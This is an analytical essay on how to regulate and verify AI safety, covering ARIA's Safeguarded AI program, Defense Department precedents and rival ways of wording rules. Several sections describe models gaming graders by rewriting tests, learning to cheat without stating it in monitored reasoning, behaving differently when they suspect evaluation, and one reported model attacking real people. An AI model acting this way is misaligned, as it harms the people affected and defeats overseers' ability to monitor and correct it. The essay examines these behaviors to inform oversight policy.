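Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* focuses on the gap between a model and the world. Engineers used a proof tool on the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software. The tool could rule out certain faults in the code but not a broken transistor or a bad landing site. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

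Biology is even harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. One commenter replied that this misrepresents the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues make a much narrower suggestion, DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it never skips the check. The commenter is right about that example, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

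In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, similarly complains that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and working out whether each is serious. He also objects that language models have far too many weights to verify. That objection applies to proofs about the network itself, but much less to a gatekeeper that checks only the network's outputs.

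Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that researchers who build a world model at least write theirs down where others can challenge them. They add that if an AI can carry out a complicated plan against people, it must be able to predict the world well, so an accurate enough world model must be possible. The first answer is stronger, because the second shows only that such a model could exist, not that engineers could build one they understand before they need it.

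A related problem is specifying what counts as harm. Battery charge is easy to measure, whereas a chatbot's advice may help one person and hurt another. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an imperfect substitute for "harm" may fail once a capable system starts optimizing for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Their design looks workable for narrow machines, but nobody has yet written the specification for a general assistant.

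### What ARIA changed

ARIA had set aside £18 million of the program's money for one non-profit organization to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but stopped the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought these models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every team.

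The agency then canceled a planned call for physical applications, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. The program was meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than an ordinary chatbot, while ARIA could still hope that companies would not release the riskiest models openly. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency changed course because it now considers that hope "falsified". Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director.

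Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. In 2026, ARIA opened a new call for some teams to build and verify security-critical software and for others to attack it. A precedent is DARPA's HACMS program, in which verified software withstood determined attacks on real machines, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

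These changes bring the program closer to work its critics had accepted. Software is already written in a formal language, so a proof about it leaves a smaller gap between the model and the real thing than a proof about a human body does. Dickson expected code verification to remain worthwhile, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supported using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA attributes the changes to the pace of AI and to politics, not to the critics' objections.

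The program's aim has also changed, from limiting what an AI system could do to mainly checking what it has made. It is useful to prove that a firewall written by an untrustworthy model has no flaw of a specified kind, but the proof doesn't show whether the model would deceive its users in a conversation. Ammann lists the reliability of the models themselves among the program's open questions.

### What machine-checked proofs contribute

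In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in languages that let a computer check every step. This supports one part of ARIA's bet. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI on a loop in which one model translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and a simple program checks the results. The checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that found it. Until recently, proving even a small operating system correct took experts years, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the program, but AI can now do much of the work.

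A marble in a bowl must come to rest because its energy keeps falling. To prove that a controller keeps a system stable, engineers can find a quantity that falls in the same way, called a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a power grid run by a neural network is very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. ARIA wants AI to search for these functions and a small trusted program to check them.

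The advances help less with the rest of the design. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the exact statement of a famous conjecture, but a safety engineer has to write the statement to be proved. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI could prove that it does. ARIA hopes that proof-checking will give AI companies training feedback that is harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof covers every case. This would stop a model from passing by memorizing the test cases, but the model could still exploit a gap in the specification.

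Dickson had predicted this division, writing that AI would probably help with proving but much less with modeling and specification. Ammann's plan reflects the same concern. As proofs become easier to produce, people must rely on the specifications and assumptions behind them, so part of the program now develops tools that help people write and audit these. It also funds work on showing that a proof describes the version of the machine actually in use, which addresses another of Dickson's objections.

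### The price of a new direction

A call for proposals can change a field only if researchers respond to it. The economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded to such calls from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The agency accepts proposals on any health topic, but it also sets money aside for specific topics and requests applications on them. Myers measured how similar several hundred of these requests from 2006 to 2009 were to scientists' earlier publications, then examined who applied.

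In simplified form, a scientist applies if

*p* × *V* > *k* + *s*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the value of the grant to the scientist, *k* is the cost of writing the proposal and *s* is the cost of changing direction. A bigger grant attracts more rivals, which lowers *p*, so Myers's model has to account for each scientist's expectations about the others. By comparing how applications rise with the money on offer and fall with the distance from a scientist's earlier work, he could express that distance in dollars.

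According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* also reports that scientists responded much more to requests close to their existing work. However, the published version, Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

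On those figures, the AI safety grants are too small to get many researchers to switch to very different topics. NSF's smaller awards are at most about $270,000 a year, and the Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000 in total. The comparison is rough, because a biologist may need new equipment and staff to change topic, while a machine learning researcher may need only computing time. The Alignment Project also made the change smaller by letting researchers use their own methods. Its economists are still doing economics, and its Stanford researchers are developing a technique that one of them had already invented. This approach is an inexpensive way to bring new ideas to a problem, but it favors ideas that applicants already have.

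### Small grants beside company budgets

Excluding DARPA's program, the four budgets total about $170 million over several years. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each told investors to expect capital spending of more than $100 billion that year, much of it on AI data centers. The combined grants are less than 0.2% of one such budget. Most of the companies' money pays for buildings and chips, so the comparison shows their scale rather than their spending on safety research, which they rarely disclose. OpenAI also provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support the project too.

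Defenders of public grants reply that a small sum can matter where companies have little reason to invest. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many problems important to national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. ARIA's experience supports their argument only for some kinds of work. Companies wanted models that could reason and write code, so they developed the skills ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on. They had less reason to build free tools for auditing specifications, which ARIA still funds.

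Better evidence would be a method that began with a small safety grant and that a leading laboratory then adopted. Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, partly fit. Open Philanthropy helped fund Apollo when it started in 2023, and OpenAI had Apollo test its o1 model before release and published the findings in 2024. However, the grant came before the 2025 call, and OpenAI adopted a way to examine models, not build them. By contrast, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the training of models on human preferences, now a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. That method also improved the companies' products, so they had a commercial reason to pay for it.

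It is too early to judge most of the newer grants. NSF's longest projects can run for four years, Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, and the Alignment Project's first researchers have only just started. ARIA does have a plan for adoption. It will release its toolkit for free, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on the proof problems because they are always looking for harder tasks. If they do, their next models should be better at proving software correct, even if no company installs a gatekeeper.

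## Asking for a property without fixing the method

ARIA replaced its plan within months when commercial models overtook it. Rules that bind vendors are harder to change because companies have already built products and tools around them. In the 1980s the US Defense Department adopted two such rules that named a technique: one required mathematical specifications for the most secure computers, and the other required a particular programming language.

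### The Orange Book

In 1983 the department published criteria for judging how well a computer protects secrets, which people called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes it as part of a change in strategy, from paying researchers to build secure systems to evaluating the ones that companies sold. The book defined seven classes. The lower ones mostly listed functions, such as individual logins and a record of what each user did. The mark of class A1, according to the online guide *The Orange Book*, was a formal top-level specification. To get this rating, a company had to

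1. state the security policy as a mathematical model, which usually forbade users to read files above their clearance and forbade programs that handle secrets to write to less secret files
2. write a formal specification of what each of the system's operations does
3. prove, with a verification tool the government had endorsed, that no operation can break the policy
4. argue less formally that the program code matches the specification
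5. search for covert channels, which leak data without breaking the model's rules.

For example, a program that can read secrets might fill the disk to signal a 1 and empty it to signal a 0. A second program, which lacks clearance, can then read the message by checking the free space. Designers could not remove every such channel in practice, so the criteria focused on how fast a channel could leak information.

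Honeywell's SCOMP reached A1 in the mid-1980s, but few systems followed. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent years developing an A1 system but canceled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales. The lower classes had more influence on ordinary products. Microsoft designed Windows NT to meet class C2 and received the rating in 1995, though only for a computer with no network connection.

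By then most buyers wanted networks. Marvin Schaefer acknowledges in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the seven classes explicitly addressed standalone computers. A 2001 critique on the mailing list Information Security News added that companies face different threats than armies do, and that the underlying model ignored many of the everyday problems companies have.

Schaefer, who helped to produce the Orange Book, defends it as a collection of what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's essay for its thirtieth anniversary, calls the book's preset packages of functions and evidence well thought out but says they did not suit other kinds of product. The international Common Criteria, which replaced the book, let buyers and vendors combine functions and evidence much more freely. After almost 15 years, it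 too moved back towards plainer requirements and more predictable evaluations, apparently because vendors needed to know what would be enough to pass.

### A compulsory programming language

The Defense Department created the programming language Ada in the 1970s, when its projects were using hundreds of languages. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), the department required Ada for new software from 1987. The language catches many mistakes automatically. A programmer can declare that an altitude lies between 0 and 60,000 feet and is a different type of number from a distance in meters. Ada then rejects a program that adds the two, and raises an error if the altitude falls below zero while the program runs.

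These checks make reliable software easier to write but do not guarantee reliability. Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its guidance software, written in Ada, tried to store a number that was too large for the space provided. Ada's check raised an error, but the engineers had not written any code to handle it. They had reused the software from an earlier rocket, on which the number had stayed small enough to fit.

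The commercial software market had grown quickly and mostly used other languages. Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) called the mandate "often unpopular" and reported that the National Research Council advised keeping it only for weapons and other warfighting software. The Council reasoned that such software needs more reliability, safety and security than popular commercial programs. It also recommended spending $15 million a year to keep Ada up to date. The Defense Department instead dropped the mandate altogether in 1997.

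Engineers still choose Ada for some aircraft and railway systems, even though the mandate has ended, and a subset of the language called SPARK lets them prove that a program is free of certain errors. John Keller, writing for the defense industry as the mandate was ending, quoted a software executive who thought its end might even help Ada. Many engineers disliked the language because it was compulsory, the executive said, so the mandate may have damaged the reputation of a good method.

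### Open and specified contests

Nobody ran a looser rule alongside either mandate, so their histories cannot show what a looser rule would have achieved. The US Air Force did run two kinds of rule side by side in its research contests for small businesses. In conventional contests, it specified the product it wanted. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In open contests, which began in 2018, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

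*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of winning each kind of contest. It used a method called regression discontinuity, which compares companies just above and just below the funding cutoff in the same contest. If the Air Force funded proposals that scored at least 80 points, for example, a company with 81 would probably be much like one with 79, so a later difference between them would mostly reflect the award.

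Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they tied winners more closely to the grant program, which locked in suppliers rather than a technical method. The open contests attracted different companies, including less established ones, but Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness itself also mattered.

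The result supports leaving methods open, but it is a limited guide for alignment. It covers small companies near the funding cutoff, and the open contests were still new when the researchers collected their data. The Air Force also left the purpose open, so companies could propose whatever they were already good at, whereas a funder that wants honest or correctable models has to specify that aim. The study measured commercial and military uptake, which does not show whether a product is safe.

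### Keeping a requirement current

Instead of requiring a proof for an A1 rating, the Defense Department could have required that skilled attackers fail to read a secret file after three months with the computer. Any design could pass, including designs nobody had thought of in 1983. But the test would cover only the attacks they tried, whereas a proof covers every operation in the specification. A requirement that leaves the method open can therefore provide weaker evidence than one that specifies the method.

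A safety case gives the developer a choice of evidence as well as design. It is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required such cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Specialists from NASA, the FAA and industry have proposed a similar approach for avionics. In place of the activities that DO-178C prescribes, an applicant would show that the system has three Overarching Properties:

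- Intent: the written description of its behavior correctly and completely captures what people want it to do.
- Correctness: the system does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The faulty collision alarm that passed MC/DC would fail on correctness, because it stays silent when another aircraft is very close. An applicant with a working alarm could show correctness with a Reluplex proof, a check of every possible input, or a technique that does not exist yet. Innocuity would be difficult to show for a large network, because engineers cannot trace its individual weights to requirements.

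Argued cases also depend heavily on the people who check them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Held-out tests are harder to pass by persuasion, but they become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 100 systems, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, take the same test of 1,000 questions. By luck alone, the best will score about 83 percent. If other teams copy that system, they are copying a lucky result, as a new set of questions would reveal. But new test data is expensive, and it helps little if testers make it in the same way as the old data. IARPA used new models in every round of TrojAI, and many detectors still depended on how the testers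 had trained those models.

Change control plans like those for medical devices would not cover an unforeseen switch to a different kind of model. An expiry date would, because the rule lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it. The best length depends on how fast the field moves. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *q* the chance each year that a better method appears, and *c* the yearly cost of keeping the old rule after that. If a better method appears, it does so on average halfway through a term of *T* years, so the average yearly cost is roughly

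*r* / *T* + *q* × *c* × *T* / 2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*r* / (*q* × *c*)). With a review cost of $2 million, a yearly cost of $10 million and a 10 percent chance of a better method each year, the best term is two years. If the chance is 2.5 percent, the best term is four years.

A useful rule with a short term can lapse by accident. The law behind the Air Force's small-business contests expired in September 2025. The following April, Clouse (2026) reported in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization* that new contests had opened after Congress extended the program through fiscal year 2031.

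Funding rival methods reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one. If three independent approaches each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 66 percent. But the sponsor has to pay for three teams, and the benefit shrinks if the approaches share a false assumption. For example, three methods that all rely on a model's written reasoning would fail together if that reasoning stopped being informative.

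### One requirement in three wordings

A model games its grader when it gets a high score by exploiting the way someone checks its work. A coding model that earns rewards for passing tests, for instance, may rewrite the tests. A government that wants models to do this rarely could word an invented rule in any of these ways:

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Method | Developers must train the model with a monitor that reads its written reasoning and penalizes any plan to cheat. |
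| Test score | On 1,000 held-out coding tasks that offer a way to cheat, graders may find cheating in no more than 1 percent. |
| Argued case | Developers must argue that undetected cheating will affect no more than 0.5 percent of tasks, list their assumptions and let outside experts check the evidence. |

Current research suggests that a new type of model could realistically do most of its reasoning internally and write little of it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that some architecture changes make models better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models a core pillar of its safety cases, and has so far relied partly on reading what they write.

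The developer of the new model can follow the method rule exactly, and the model may still cheat as often as before, because the monitor finds no plan to cheat in the few words it can read and so imposes no penalty. The rule was risky even for the old type of model. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalized for writing down its intention to cheat can learn to keep cheating without writing it down.

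The test score still applies because it concerns what the model does, but it depends on graders recognizing cheating. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases. Suppose the old model cheats on 3 percent of tasks and graders, helped by its written reasoning, notice two thirds of the cases. The measured rate is 2 percent, and the model fails. The new model also cheats on 3 percent of tasks, but graders notice only a quarter of the cases. Its measured rate is 0.75 percent, so it passes even though it cheats just as often.

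In the argued case for the old model, the developer might estimate that the model tries to cheat on 2 percent of tasks and that a monitor reading its reasoning catches 95 percent of these attempts. Undetected cheating would then affect 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent of tasks. Because the case lists readable reasoning as an assumption, a reviewer can see that it doesn't hold for the new model. If a monitor that sees only the model's actions catches 60 percent of attempts, the figure rises to 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent, which is above the limit. The developer must then find other evidence, such as measurements of internal activity, or train the model to cheat less. This works only if the rule treats a change of model type as a reason to reopen the case.

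AI companies already write cases of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong.

The outside check on that argument was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, was based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak reasoning, but they cannot easily tell whether the evidence is accurate. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of employees.

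### Models that suspect a test

Speech researchers could check a system's output against a human transcript, but testers have no such reference for a model's intentions. They have to infer those from behavior, and a capable model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Volkswagen deliberately built this fault into its diesel cars, with software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

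Models are becoming more alert to tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

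If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of bad behavior in similar cases is below about 0.3 percent. If only the 4 percent of cases in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test are informative, testers have 40 cases, and the upper limit rises to about 7 percent. That assumption is pessimistic, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing its behavior.

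Testers can try to measure whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's automated audits found that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous cheema (2026), objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behavior. A rule could require that estimate. Developers might run the same scenarios twice, once normally and once after weakening the internal signals associated with tests, and report the difference. The comparison would be unreliable if they missed some of the signals, or if weakening them affected the model in other ways.

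Bad behavior in a test remains informative even if the model suspects a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment. A rule could therefore disqualify a model for failing a test without treating a pass as enough to approve it.

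Another response is to make tests more like normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behavior based on simulations of the company's internal coding-agent traffic. Familiar work should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but it may offer few chances to do something rare and disastrous. Evaluators can also study records from actual use, much as European regulators now measure car emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. This avoids the problem of a model recognizing a test, but the records come too late to prevent the first serious failure.

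These replies reduce the problem but do not solve it. Of the three wordings, a required test score is the most affected, because it relies on nothing else. A required method also depends on testing, since whoever wrote the rule must have used some test to decide that the method worked. An argued case can include several kinds of evidence and an account of how much depends on the model not recognizing a test, but it would still lack a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

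### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, mostly sets goals for makers of high-risk systems, such as appropriate accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. It may use another method, but then it has to persuade the authorities without that presumption. An optional standard can therefore become a method requirement in practice, especially for a small company.

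The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the standards were not ready. This delay is a drawback of requiring properties before anyone has agreed how to demonstrate them. But the Commission requested the standards in 2023, and if they had been finished on time, they might have suited that year's models better than the agents of 2026.

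For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster instrument, a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign it commit to assessing severe risks, evaluating their models with up-to-date methods and explaining in a report why the remaining risk is acceptable. These commitments are closer to an argued case than to a checklist, and developers can change their methods as techniques change.

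The law is less flexible about which models it treats as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This threshold measures training computation rather than a property of the model, so a developer who gets the same abilities with less computation can fall below it. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model individually, but either step works only if officials notice the problem in time.

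### The November 2026 proposals

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for US legislation on the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control over the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that agencies or organizations they license would run the tests, and that the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

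The first three principles require evidence but leave developers free to choose a training method, as long as evaluators do not insist on familiar ones. The limit on self-improvement, however, restricts how companies develop models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a much stronger model could not help build its successors, however well aligned it seemed. This restriction is defensible while alignment is so hard to measure, but someone still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

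David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they have a single family of models, while businesses that use many small custom models cannot. His argument could hold if, for example, an assessment costs $2 million per model. A laboratory with one model and $10 billion in sales would pay 0.02 percent of its sales, while a company with 30 custom models and $20 million in sales would owe $60 million, three times its sales.

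Amodei's proposals apply to frontier models, which would exempt most such companies. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, so a complete exemption carries risk. Congress could instead scale the required evidence to the harm a model could do, as DO-178C does for flight software, and let companies that adapt a model reuse the original developer's assessment.

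Regulatory capture could also come through the choice of method. If a law accepted only the interpretability tools that Anthropic uses, rivals would have to copy its research program. A rule that accepts any sound evidence for the same property would avoid this, but it needs independent evaluators, and it is hard to find enough qualified people who have not worked for the laboratories and do not hope to. In September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether AI companies should regulate themselves, and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

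*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Europe's strict liability rules for software start on December 9, 2026. Liability lets developers use any method and needs no approved test. A company pays if its defective product causes harm. This works for injuries that courts can trace and a company can afford to compensate. It gives much less protection against a disaster that exceeds the company's assets, or against a model that hides its part in one.

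The proposals may not become law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. If Congress acts, it could put the required properties in the statute, let an agency decide which kinds of evidence to accept, and make each decision expire after two or three years. The agency could then drop an outdated test without waiting for a new law.
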